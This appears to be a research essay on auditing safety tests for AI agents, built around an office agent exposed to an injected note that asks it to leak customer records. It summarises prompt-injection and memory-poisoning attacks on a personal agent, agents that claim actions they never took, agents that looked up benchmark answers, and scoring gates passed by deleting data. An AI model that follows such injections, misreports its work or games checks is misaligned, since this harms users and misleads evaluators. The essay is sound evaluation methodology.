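All three misses came from the same variant, a scorer that suppresses an internal error. The invariant about errors applies only if the scorer raises one, so the defect kept the check from running, and the suite recorded it as "not applicable". A summary by class would have hidden this gap, because the suite detected at least one variant of every class on every target. Evaluators who deliberately provoke an error can close the gap by failing the scorer if no error appears.

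Four of the eight checks each caught at least one fault that all the others missed. The do-nothing control did so most often, in 15 combinations. The final-state check caught nothing that the others missed, but it detects a faithful copy of the real τ-bench fault, so a check that looks redundant on one set of injected faults may still be worth keeping.

The office evaluators could use the method on their table of prepared runs. They could change the scorer to always return 0, which should make the two runs with leaks fail. They could also change it to skip attachments, which should make the run with the spreadsheet fail. If every prepared run still gets its expected verdict after a change, the table needs another row.

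Chen wrote both the checks and the faults, so 54 of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults. *Bounded Loops* measured how much difference this can make in software that gives an agent a job and uses a separate program, called a gate, to decide whether the job is done. The researchers damaged finished work and counted how often the gates accepted it. To keep their knowledge of the gates from influencing the damage, they used a generator that could not import a gate or read its source code, and they labelled each damaged item by the edit they had made, never by the gate's response. After the researchers repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged items. The researchers then froze the gates and applied a new family of edits, and the gates accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged items. The earlier zero therefore meant mainly that the researchers had repaired every weakness the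 old edits could expose.

A broken program may also hang instead of failing. When the same researchers undid one repair to see whether a test would fail, the program went into an endless loop and the test never finished. They recommend setting a time limit for each injected fault and recording a separate result when a run exceeds it, because a run that never reaches the check doesn't show that the check held.

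Some benchmarks don't permit this kind of audit. Chen tried the eight checks on a second benchmark but could not estimate any detection rate, because an outside harness cannot rebuild the reference solution's final state from that benchmark's records. Chen therefore had no known correct state to test against.

### When the judge reads a blank page

Many evaluators use a language model as the scorer because it can assess behaviour that no simple rule describes. The model receives only the text that other software prepares for it. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how one pipeline prepared this text and found that most of the steps to be scored were blank when they reached the model.

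A program called a renderer turns a recorded agent run into a packet of text with one step marked. The judge then answers whether that step was wrong or counterproductive, with "yes", "no" or "cannot decide". The original purpose was to learn whether judges change their verdict when they can see what happened next, so each step came in a short packet that ended at that step and a full packet that continued to the end of the run. The researchers marked two steps in each of 30 runs, one that a benchmark had labelled an error and one it had labelled correct.

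The renderer copied the text of each message but not the structured field that holds tool calls. Agents often call a tool without writing anything, so 53 of the 60 marked steps were empty. The other seven had text but were also missing their tool calls.

Every packet still matched its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, because the pipeline computed the hashes after the renderer had left the calls out of the packets. The matches showed only that nobody had altered the packets since then.

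Xia and colleagues gave the short packets to five judges, twice each, and counted a flag when a judge answered yes both times. These are the results for the blank steps:

| Judge | Blank error steps flagged | Blank correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 of 26 | 13 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 of 26 | 22 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 26 | 7 of 27 |
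| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 of 26 | 17 of 27 |

The judges also differed in their prompts, settings and the way they received the packets, so the table does not rank the models. It does show that four of them marked an action as wrong without being able to see it, and that Luna marked correct steps as wrong slightly more often than errors. Three of the judges might have seemed to do quite well from the error column alone.

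Claude Opus 5 behaved more sensibly. It answered "cannot decide" both times on every blank error step and at least once on every blank correct step. But the judges had no way to report a defective packet, and the analysis scored an abstention as zero, the same as not flagging the step.

These zeros distorted the main finding. The researchers measured the effect of later context by

$$G = (F_E - P_E) - (F_C - P_C),$$

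where $F$ and $P$ are the numbers of flags with full and short packets, and $E$ and $C$ stand for error steps and correct steps. For Claude Opus 5, the original packets gave $(17 - 2) - (2 - 0) = 13$, so later context seemed to help the judge a great deal in finding errors. After the researchers had restored the tool calls, the result was $(22 - 20) - (2 - 2) = 2$. The judge could now recognise most errors from the short packet. The reduction of 11 amounts to 0.37 per run, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.53, and the remaining effect is too small to distinguish from none.

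The judges' answers never identified the cause. An evaluator could have found it directly by rendering a message that contains only a tool call and looking for that call in the packet. For the office agent, the call would email customer records to the outside address, and the packet must show the recipient and the records. The packet should also omit what the judge isn't supposed to know, such as the correct label.

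A second problem was that bad packets could reach the judge even after an error. Xia and colleagues replaced the judge with a stub that recorded what it read, then introduced 19 faults. In one, the program that builds the packets deleted a tool call and exited with an error, but the later programs ran anyway and the stub read the damaged packet. The packet's hash still matched because the failed build had computed it from the damaged text.

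They then added three controls in turn. The first stopped the pipeline when any step failed, which dealt with 11 of the faults. The second checked the files again just before use, which caught 4 more, including packets that someone had changed after the earlier check. The third required every tool result to match a tool call, which caught another 3. The one remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran, so it did no harm. Two cases without an injected fault went through normally.

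The controls would still miss at least one kind of change. If a packet's line endings change after the build but before the pipeline copies the file for the judge, the new hash will match the changed file. The researchers also chose this pipeline because they knew of the rendering fault, and they knew the code when they wrote the 19 cases. The controls stopped 18 of them, which shows that they work as designed but is weak evidence of how often they would stop faults in other pipelines.

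### Checks that cannot fail

Two programs had checked the packets in that pipeline, and both reported that all ten requirements were met, but some of their checks could not fail. One check was supposed to compare each packet's current hash with the expected one. It computed both hashes from the text it had just loaded, so they always matched. The check could detect a change only if the expected hash came from a record made before the change could have happened.

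The plan also told both programs to check the copies that the judge would read, but one ran before those copies existed and the other read the archived originals. Third, both programs confirmed that every tool call had a result, but neither confirmed that every result had a call. Of the 34 faults that reached both programs, this was the only one they both missed. The programs were written separately but from the same plan, so their independence gave less protection than it seemed to. A version that added the missing check but looked for calls only in the agent's messages raised 40 false alarms, because the simulated customers in these runs could also call tools.

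*Bounded Loops* found 47 gates in its own catalogue that could pass vacuously. One gate checked that a set of accounts had equal debits and credits and that every transaction had a category. Both are true of an empty file, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. Another gate looked for invented legal citations, but it searched the document only for citations to law reports on a known list and verified those. It therefore passed a document that cited an invented case from a report outside the list.

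Reading the code does not expose such a gate, because each line is correct and reasonable. The usual remedy is to check that the thing exists before checking its properties. The accounts gate now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing. The office agent's scorer checks that no email in the mailbox copy sends customer records to an outside address, which is also true of an empty copy. The scorer can first require the colleague's summary to be in that copy. If it is missing, either the agent never finished the job or the copy is bad, and the score of 0 should not be accepted without an explanation.

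That remedy doesn't help when what is being tested is present and supplies its own verdict. *Bounded Loops* calls this self-attestation. In one example, the harness required a non-empty reason with every passing verdict, but it checked for emptiness with a function that the gate could redefine, so an empty reason could pass. In another, a test of an installer used a fake version of Python that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse them, so the test kept passing while the installer failed for users. The remedy in these cases is to take the deciding value from a source that the tested program does not control. The fake mail server in an office test needs the same care, because a fake that accepts malformed addresses could record leaks that no real server would have delivered.

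### System state or the agent's own account

A scorer that reads only the agent's final message relies entirely on the agent's own account of what it did. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the agent's words and the system state disagree. It gave 117 dangerous requests to an agent on a real Linux system, using six models and three runs of each request. One language model judged snapshots of the system and another judged what the agent had said.

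The first two columns of figures below show the share of cases in which the dangerous act took place, according to each kind of evidence. The shares based on words are sums of the paper's categories.

| Model | By system state | By the agent's words | Cases where the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5% | 71.5% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 71.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 60.1% | 10.0% |
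| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 60.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.8% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 42.4% | 8.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that scoring agents by their words makes them look safer than they are, but their overall rates do not show this. For five of the models, the rate scored from words is slightly higher than the rate scored from acts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the verdicts differ in almost one case in ten, but the errors run in opposite directions and cancel out, so the two rates are the same to one decimal place. Across the models, the agent claimed an act that had not happened in 4.56% to 6.02% of cases, and the act happened without the agent's words indicating it in 2.87% to 4.84%. The paper describes the second group as refusals, but its rules also include cases where the agent agreed to the request without confirming that it had finished.

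Some of the disagreement may come from the judges' own errors. People checked 351 of the cases, and their labels differed from the state judge's in 1.99% and from the word judge's in 3.99%. Together these errors could account for up to 6 percentage points of the disagreement, so hidden acts may be rarer than the figures suggest. The cancellation still shows that comparing totals can miss a scorer's errors. When a safety test based on the agent's words reports zero violations, cancellation can't correct the count, because every hidden act is a missed violation.

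System state is better evidence, if the scorer reads the right part of it. Huang and colleagues tell the agent that writes their checks to look for traces that the software itself keeps, such as a later start time after a restart. They say that a file the tested agent writes about the event "is not evidence", and they don't allow tasks that ask for an event that leaves no trace. A snapshot of the system can also miss an act that the agent has undone or concealed. If the office agent emails the customer list and then deletes the message from its sent folder, the folder no longer shows the email. The scorer should instead read the mail server's own record of deliveries, which the agent cannot edit.

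Some behaviour consists only of what the agent writes. If the rule were that the agent must not mislead its colleague, the scorer would need to score its messages by comparing them with the system state. Messages also help to explain a score of zero, since they may show whether the agent declined to send the records or tried and failed. It therefore makes sense to record both the messages and the system state, score actions by the state, and read the runs in which the two disagree. If the agent writes that it logged every lookup but the log is empty, either the claim is false or the log tool lost the entries, and the recorded tool calls will show which.

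## Which runs belong in the count

Even when the scorer judges every run correctly, the evaluators still have to decide which runs to count, and that decision alone can produce a result of zero. Suppose the office agent tries to email customer records outside in 30% of its runs, but the mail tool crashes each time because the attached list is too long. The harness replaces crashed runs until it has 100 complete ones. It will need about 143 runs in total, and the agent will try to leak records in about 43 of them, but the evaluators will report 0 of 100.

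The opposite mistake is to divide by all the runs, including those in which the agent never saw the note. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by sorting the runs before calculating a rate.

| Run | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and declined | The agent read the note and did not carry it out | Why: it may have refused, overlooked or misunderstood the instruction |
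| Exposed and violated | The note can lead this agent to leak records | How often other notes would |
| Never exposed | The task ended without a leak | How the agent responds to the note |
| Crashed or timed out | How far the agent had got | What it would have done next |
| Unable to act | The agent and the harness do not work together | Whether the agent would hold back if it could act |

Suppose that of the 100 office runs, 6 crashed, 24 finished without the agent opening the note, and 70 exposed the agent to the note without a violation. Dividing by 100 gives the rate at which this task ends in a leak. The 24 unexposed runs belong in that count because a real attacker would also fail whenever the agent left the note unopened. To measure how often the agent obeys a note it has read, the denominator should be 70. Both rates are 0%, but zero violations in 70 runs is weaker evidence of a low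 true rate than zero in 100.

The 6 crashed runs should not be counted as clean. The leak rate across all 100 runs is between 0%, if none of the crashed runs would have ended in a leak, and 6%, if all of them would have. If the 3 runs with a log entry were among those that completed, counting the crashed runs the same way gives a logging rate between 3% and 9%.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count timeouts. In most of their analyses, Jia and colleagues dropped runs in which the agent used up its token budget without acting, and reported how many they dropped. When they studied how reliable a benchmark's single-run labels are, they counted such runs as "did not obey", because a benchmark would have recorded them that way.

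### Bounds for runs that the records do not settle

A complete run can also lack a clear result, if the harness did not save the evidence that would decide it. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, examined the saved records of five benchmarks with checklists based on each benchmark's own definition of success. They labelled a record a pass if the evidence supported success, a fail if it contradicted success, and unknown if it could not decide. With $P$ supported passes and $U$ unknown records among $N$ records, the success rate must lie between

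$$\frac{P}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P+U}{N}.$$

The lower bound assumes that every unknown record was a failure, and the upper bound that every one was a success.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Bounds from the evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
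| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a phone, has wide bounds because many records lack the state of the phone after the agent finished. Its reported score of 61.0% may be right, but the records establish only 15.9%. In the retail benchmark, nearly every record is decidable, but the reported score is six points above the highest value the evidence allows, because the scorer sometimes accepted runs in which a required action had failed.

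In the office example, if a pass means that no customer records left the company, then $P$ is 94, $U$ is 6 and $N$ is 100. The pass rate is between 94% and 100%, so the violation rate is again between 0% and 6%. Gao and Zhou apply their bounds only to completed records, so treating crashed runs as unknown extends their method. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026), a system for assessing agents that change stored data, instead counts interrupted runs separately and has evaluators declare how they treat those runs. The office evaluators could likewise report 0 violations in 94 complete runs, with 6 interrupted.

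In an experiment with AgentEval, the success rate depended on how evaluators counted unresolved runs. Of 32 runs, 30 finished, and the full check passed 23 of those, failed 2 and left 5 unresolved because the test withheld a reply that would have settled what the agent should do. Dropping the unresolved runs gives a success rate of 92% (23 of 25), while keeping them as unknown gives a range of 77% to 93%. A simpler check of only whether the agent had reached the goal counted all five as failures, which gives 77%.

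Gao points out that these bounds limit the true rate only if every unresolved run has a true answer and the settled labels are correct. The first condition is doubtful for the five runs above, because the right action in them depended on a reply that never came. The bounds also account only for what is missing from these runs, not for how a new batch might differ by chance, so they aren't a confidence interval.

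Dropping unknown cases can also reward whoever hides the evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes this point about online shops, which it scores on how well shopping agents can use them. One shop's bot barrier hid all its offers and policies, so only 15% of the assessment could be completed, and the bounds on its score were 7.5 to 92.5 out of 100. Another shop had 90% coverage and bounds of 45 to 55. Both shops passed half of what could be checked, so they would have received the same score if only the readable pages had counted. The paper prints the coverage and bounds beside every score, and gives no rank when coverage is low.

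Leaving out invalid runs can still be reasonable. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts a run as a clean observation only if the task and its checker are valid and the result is a pass, a partial success or a fail. A broken checker's verdicts provide no evidence about the agent, so there is no reason to include them in the average. But readers need to know how many runs the evaluators left out, since a rate based on 95 valid runs out of 100 deserves more trust than one based on 40 out of 100.

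### The exposed runs are a selected group

Even the 70 exposed runs may not give a clean measure of how the agent responds to the note, because the agent's own behaviour affected which runs were exposed. Suppose that when it works hastily, it skips the vendor's papers and also obeys instructions more readily. The 70 runs would then be the careful ones, and had the agent opened the note in the other 24, it might have obeyed more often.

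The evaluators can set limits on how often the agent would obey the note if it always read it. The outcome is unknown for the 24 unexposed runs as well as the 6 crashed ones, so the rate of obedience could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, a much weaker result than 0 of 70 suggests.

Selection can also distort a comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose that without a warning about vendor papers, the agent opens the note in 90 of 100 runs and obeys it in 9. With the warning, it opens the note in 30 of 100 runs and obeys it in 6. The rate of obedience among exposed runs doubles from 10% to 20%, although the number of leaks falls by a third. The warning may have kept the agent from opening the note mainly in runs where it would have resisted anyway.

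### Forced exposure

The remedy is to put the stimulus into the agent's context in every run, rather than let the agent choose whether to read it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) did this with OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email and payment accounts. OpenClaw keeps files about its owner, its own character and what it has learned, and loads them into the model's context at the start of each session.

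In the first session of each attack, the attacker tried to get the agent to write a false entry into one of these files, for example that the attacker's web address was the owner's backup location. In a later session, an innocent-sounding request to copy some settings to "my backup location" could lead the agent to upload the owner's credentials. An attack could fail because the agent rejected the false entry, or because it accepted the entry but did not act on it later. To separate these two causes, the researchers ran further tests in which they wrote the false entry into the file themselves before the session began.

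These results are for attacks on the identity files, which include the owner's profile. Each model had 130 runs in each arrangement (26 cases, each run five times), and the counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Accepted the false entry | Did the harm, full attack | Did the harm, entry preloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 116 | 111 | 121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 111 | 98 | 119 |
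| GPT-5.4 | 125 | 82 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43 | 79 |

Opus 4.6 accepted the false entry in 85 runs and did the harm in at most 43 of those (51%). That is an upper limit because the models sometimes did the harm without any false entry. When the entry was preloaded, the rate was 61%. Counting only the runs in which the model accepted the entry would therefore have underestimated how often it does the harm once a false entry is in place. The rates may differ because Opus 4.6 tends to reject the entries that would be most dangerous later.

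Selection can't fully explain the results for GPT-5.4, though, because the model rejected the entry in only 5 of 130 runs. Even if all 5 had otherwise ended in harm, the total would have risen from 82 to 87, well short of 99. Chance may account for part of the gap. The researchers' wording in the file may also have worked better than the agent's own, in which case preloading affected the results through wording as well as exposure.

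Forced exposure also removes the agent's chance to reject the entry, which is its first defence. The full attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 33% of runs. Because that figure includes runs in which the model rejected the entry, it is a better guide to what an attacker with the same material could expect. If an entry gets in some other way, the preloaded figure is more informative. Evaluators should report both figures and check the saved requests for the preloaded text.

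Another OpenClaw attack led to violations without exposing the model to the malicious instruction. The researchers installed an add-on whose script contained a hidden harmful command. Opus 4.6 ran such scripts without inspecting them, so the harm occurred in every run. When the malicious instruction was in the add-on's written description, which the model reads, the harm occurred in 3.3% of runs. The paper's headline rate for Opus 4.6 under this class of attack, 55.4%, averages the two. The runs with hidden scripts show a weakness in how the agent handles add-ons, but are not evidence that the model obeys malicious instructions.

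Jia and colleagues also forced exposure by starting their reruns just after the agent had read an injection. Nearly all the models in their study started from runs recorded with one small model, Qwen3-8B, so they faced the same situations. However, a model may begin in a position it would never have reached by itself. The starting points are also still selective, because they include only the injections that Qwen3-8B happened to read.

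For the office agent, the evaluators could have the harness request the file on the agent's behalf, so that each run begins with the note already open. If 100 such runs also produce no leak, the 24 unexposed runs are much less worrying.

### Unable or unwilling

To tell whether an agent was unable to commit a violation or refrained from it, evaluators need a capability probe, which is a short, harmless task that requires the same actions. For the office agent, the probe might be to open a file in the vendor's folder, look up five customers and email their details to a colleague who is entitled to them.

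The probe should cover the whole sequence of actions. If an agent makes a valid call 90% of the time and a leak takes three calls, the agent will complete only about 73% of the leaks it attempts. An agent that passes a one-call test may still fail the full sequence too often for a count of zero leaks to be good evidence that it didn't try.

If the agent fails the probe, its safety test result should be "not measurable", as Shaw recorded for the small model that could not produce a valid tool call. Recording 0% instead would put that model at the top of any safety ranking. The result applies only to the model in that harness, because the same model can look competent with one set of tools and helpless with another, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out.

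Some scoring rules don't distinguish an agent that declines to carry out an attack from one that can't. In the OpenClaw study, an attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Refusing, asking a question and only acknowledging the request all counted as a defence. The rule did little to distort the results there, because all four models did enough harm to show that they could act. But it would give a perfect score to a model that could write replies but not use tools.

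The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026) jointly tested three agents on realistic office and customer-service work in which they could mishandle data. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios, and the agents often mishandled data in runs where they completed the task. A weaker agent that gave up early would have had fewer chances to make these mistakes. The institutes concluded that evaluators should assess capability and data handling separately.

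Evaluators of dangerous capabilities faced a version of this problem earlier. In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published guidelines for measuring the most a model could do. The guidelines separate real failures, which come from the model's limits, from spurious ones, which a bug fix or a little more training would remove. Crashes, missing files, prompts that lack half their instructions and replies in the wrong format are all spurious. Evaluators may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. METR described its advice as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

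Most of this also applies to safety tests, except the treatment of refusals. The guidelines treat an ethical refusal as a spurious failure, because the aim is to find out what the model could do and someone could train the refusal away. In the office test, however, the evaluators hope to see a refusal. METR also allows a doubtful run to be counted as a success. The cautious equivalent in a safety test is to assume that the agent would have committed the violation, which gives the upper bound of 6%.

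### Reading the transcripts

Sorting runs correctly usually means reading some of their logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of these. Some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark and looked up the answers instead of doing the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that one agent program had access to data it should not have had, and they excluded all its results.

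Agents in one web research benchmark were told not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. From the score alone, this restraint would look like a failure to find anything.

In the office test, reading the transcripts can change which group a run belongs in. A run that crashed while the agent was attaching the customer list to an outside email is evidence of an attempted leak, even though nothing left the company. The 24 unexposed runs may include some in which the agent finished the job from the order list and others in which it wrote that it would not open unsolicited papers. Neither kind of run shows how the agent would respond to the note, but refusing to open it does protect against it.

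However, the reviewer needs the right evidence. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends tracing each failure to the environment, the saved evidence, the scorer or the agent. When the researchers removed the screenshots from the records, one model judge changed 12 verdicts and another changed 13. Both found only about half as many cases in which the benchmark had wrongly failed an agent. A model's summary of a run may lose the same information, so a person should read the original record of any run that could change the result.

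### When a control fails part-way

Suppose the office evaluators run their scripted positive control after every 20 runs, and it passes after run 40 but fails after run 60. The fault could have begun at any point between those two checks, so a count of no leaks in runs 41 to 60 is void. Runs 1 to 40 stand unless the fault turns out to have begun earlier. The harness should not start run 61 until someone has repaired the fault.

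If run 45 contained a leak, the evaluators should still report it, because a dead mail server cannot deliver an email. But keeping that run while discarding the 19 around it would distort the rate. If the server was repaired and the other 80 runs had no leaks, the result is 0 of 80 in the valid blocks, plus one known leak in a void block. Treating the other 19 runs as unknown gives bounds of 1% to 20% for all 100. A failed negative control instead casts doubt on the reported leaks. Runs with no recorded leak still count only if the same fault could not also have hidden one.

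A control that uses a real model will sometimes fail by chance. If the model normally carries out the instruction in 95% of runs, five runs will include at least one miss about 23% of the time, and three or more about 0.1% of the time. The evaluators could therefore void a block after three misses, but they need to set that threshold before they start.

The same applies to every reason for excluding a run. Suppose the customer database responded slowly in ten of the 100 runs, and the agent leaked records in one of those ten. An evaluator surprised by the leak will read that run closely, notice the slow database and may exclude the run as faulty, leaving 0 leaks in 99 runs. The other nine slow runs remain because nobody reads them as closely. A rule written beforehand would have either kept all ten, giving 1 leak in 100 runs, or removed all ten, giving 0 leaks in 90 runs with ten exclusions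 on record. In capability tests, where a developer may want a low score, METR's guidelines treat a noticeable fall in the score after researchers remove or repeat runs as a sign that they may be gaming the evaluation. In a safety test, the equivalent warning sign is a fall in the number of violations.

*Record Sufficiency* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of this rule for claims about AI agents. Before anyone can call a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, they have to specify its scope, the records that would settle it and the rule for deciding. The paper also shows that an intact log can still be incomplete, and that a record written only by the audited party cannot prove that it is complete.

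A simple rule for the office test would let the evaluators replace a run that stops before the agent starts, because the agent cannot have caused the fault. A run that stops later would stay in the count as unknown. The harness should number every run in advance and keep its log, ideally where the evaluators cannot edit it. The 43 discarded runs in which the mail tool crashed would then appear as gaps in the numbering.

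## How much a zero proves

The office agent read the vendor's note in 70 runs and never leaked anything, but its violation rate could still be above zero. An agent that leaks customer records once in every thousand exposures would leak nothing in 70 exposures about 93% of the time. Seventy clean runs can only rule out rates high enough to make that result unlikely.

### The bound when the harness misses nothing

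Let $p$ be the agent's true violation rate, the chance that it leaks records in a run where it reads the note. If the runs are independent, the chance of no leak in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Evaluators look for the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{70} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/70} \approx 4.2\%.$$

If the true rate were 4.2%, 70 clean runs would happen one time in twenty, and at any higher rate they would happen less often. This makes 4.2% the one-sided 95% upper bound. The 95% means that evaluators who always calculate their bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below 4.2%. That probability would also depend on how likely the various rates were before the test.

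The bound is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons remember it when a journal reports a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30 patients. For 70 runs, the rule gives 4.3%. To get the bound below 1%, evaluators need about 300 clean runs, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000.

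*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, has a section headed "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". In one of its negative controls, none of 20 components produced a false signal. The upper bound on the false-signal rate was 13.9%, which passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance.

### When the harness misses some violations

The 4.2% assumes that the harness would have recorded every leak. Let $s$ be the detection probability, the chance that it records a leak that has occurred. For a leak to appear in the results, the agent has to leak and the harness has to notice, which happens with probability $sp$ in each run. If there are no false alarms, the chance of recording nothing in $n$ runs is

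$$(1-sp)^n.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the same equation as before, with $sp$ in place of $p$. So $sp$ is at most 4.2%, and $p$ is at most 4.2% divided by $s$.

| Detection probability | Upper bound on the violation rate after 70 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 4% or less | None |

If $s$ is zero, the record will be empty whatever the agent does, so no number of runs can put an upper bound on its violation rate.

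Epidemiologists do the same calculation when they try to show that a population is free of an infection. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require a perfect test on every individual, so researchers must state how much uncertainty remains. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* starts from a "design prevalence", the level of infection the survey is meant to rule out, and calculates how likely so few positive tests would be at that level. The office evaluators could plan their test the same way. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they would need 59 clean runs if the harness catches every leak, and 119 if it catches half.

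### How many controls are enough

Evaluators have to estimate $s$ from positive controls. This adds a second way to be wrong, because a poor harness can pass a few controls by luck. A simple solution is to split the 5% error equally between the two estimates. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. *agent-risk* (2026), which assesses the risk of changes to AI agents, splits its error this way between two quantities it estimates from a log.

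Suppose the harness detects all of $k$ controls. The lowest detection probability that remains plausible is the one at which this would happen 2.5% of the time:

$$s_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/k}.$$

With 20 out of 20 controls detected, $s_{\text{low}}$ is 83%. For the 70 real runs, the bound on $sp$ becomes $1 - 0.025^{1/70}$, or about 5.1%. Dividing 5.1% by 0.83 gives a joint bound of 6.2%.

| Controls detected | Lowest plausible detection probability | Upper bound on the violation rate |
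|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% | None |
| 3 of 3 | 29% | 17.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% | 10.7% |
| 19 of 20 | 75% | 6.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 6.2% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% | 5.3% |

(When the harness misses a control, as in the fourth row, the lower limit comes from an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.)

One successful control shows that the channel can work, but not how often it does. A harness that catches only one leak in forty has a 2.5% chance of passing a single control. If an agent leaked records in every one of 70 runs, that harness would still have about a 17% chance of detecting none of the leaks.

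The first few controls improve the bound far more than later ones. Increasing the number of controls from 5 to 20 lowers the bound by 4.5 percentage points, while increasing it from 20 to 100 lowers it by less than one. After 20 controls, evaluators gain more from extra runs. With 20 detected controls, 700 clean runs give a bound of 0.6%. Evaluators can also split the error unevenly, and allowing 4% for the runs and 1% for the 20 controls lowers the bound for 70 runs from 6.2% to 5.7%. They must choose the split before seeing the results.

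Evaluators need more controls to establish a higher detection probability. To show with 97.5% confidence that the harness catches at least 80% of leaks, they need 17 detections in a row. For 90% they need 36, and for 99% they need 368.

### Why more runs cannot replace a control

Extra runs do not reveal a fault that affects every run, such as a closed mail server. The more likely such a fault is, the weaker the evidence a zero provides.

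Suppose that, before the test, there is a 10% chance that the harness is broken in every run and a 90% chance that it works perfectly. The evaluators compare two hypotheses: the agent never leaks, or it leaks in a fraction $p$ of runs. If it never leaks, a zero is certain. If it does leak, the harness will report zero either because it is broken or because it works and the agent happened to behave well $n$ times. A zero therefore favours "never leaks" by a factor of

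$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9(1-p)^n}.$$

The denominator cannot fall below 0.1, so the factor cannot exceed 10, whatever the value of $p$ and however many runs there are. For an agent that leaks in 10% of runs, the figures are:

| Clean runs | Factor if the harness certainly works | Factor with a 10% chance that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| 70 | About 1,600 | 9.9 |
| 700 | About $10^{32}$ | 10.0 |

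Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses would end up about 91% sure that the agent never leaks, and further runs would not help. To get past 95%, they would first have to reduce the chance of a broken harness to about 5%. Seventy zeros would also raise their estimate of that chance from 10% to 18%, because a broken harness always produces zeros.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that in 1% of line-ups, something about the procedure draws attention to the suspect, and each witness picks them 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. After the first few, each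 additional witness who agrees lowers that probability, because so much agreement is a sign of a biased line-up.

Additional clean runs can weaken the evidence in the office test too. Suppose the evaluators want to know whether the agent leaks in 1% of runs, which they would accept, or in 10%. With the same 10% chance of a broken harness, a clean record is about 6.2 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one after 45 runs, but only 5.4 times as likely after 70 and 1.01 times after 700. Even an agent that leaks in 1% of runs would almost certainly have leaked at least once in 700, so a count of zero mostly indicates a broken harness.

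A positive control removes the cap if a broken harness could not pass the control. Suppose the control bypasses some links, so that one broken harness in ten would pass. After a successful control, the chance that the harness is broken falls from 10% to 1.1%, and the cap rises from 10 to 91. The 70 clean runs then favour "never leaks" over "leaks in 10% of runs" by a factor of about 86. Without the control, no number of clean runs could raise that factor above 10.

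### The evidential ceiling

Even with a perfect harness, the size of a test limits how much its result can prove. Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, calls this limit the evidential ceiling in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. It is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that risk is elevated rather than acceptable, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur calculates it for tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model.

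If a riskier model causes harm at rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one at rate $p_s$, a clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds in favour of "riskier" by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

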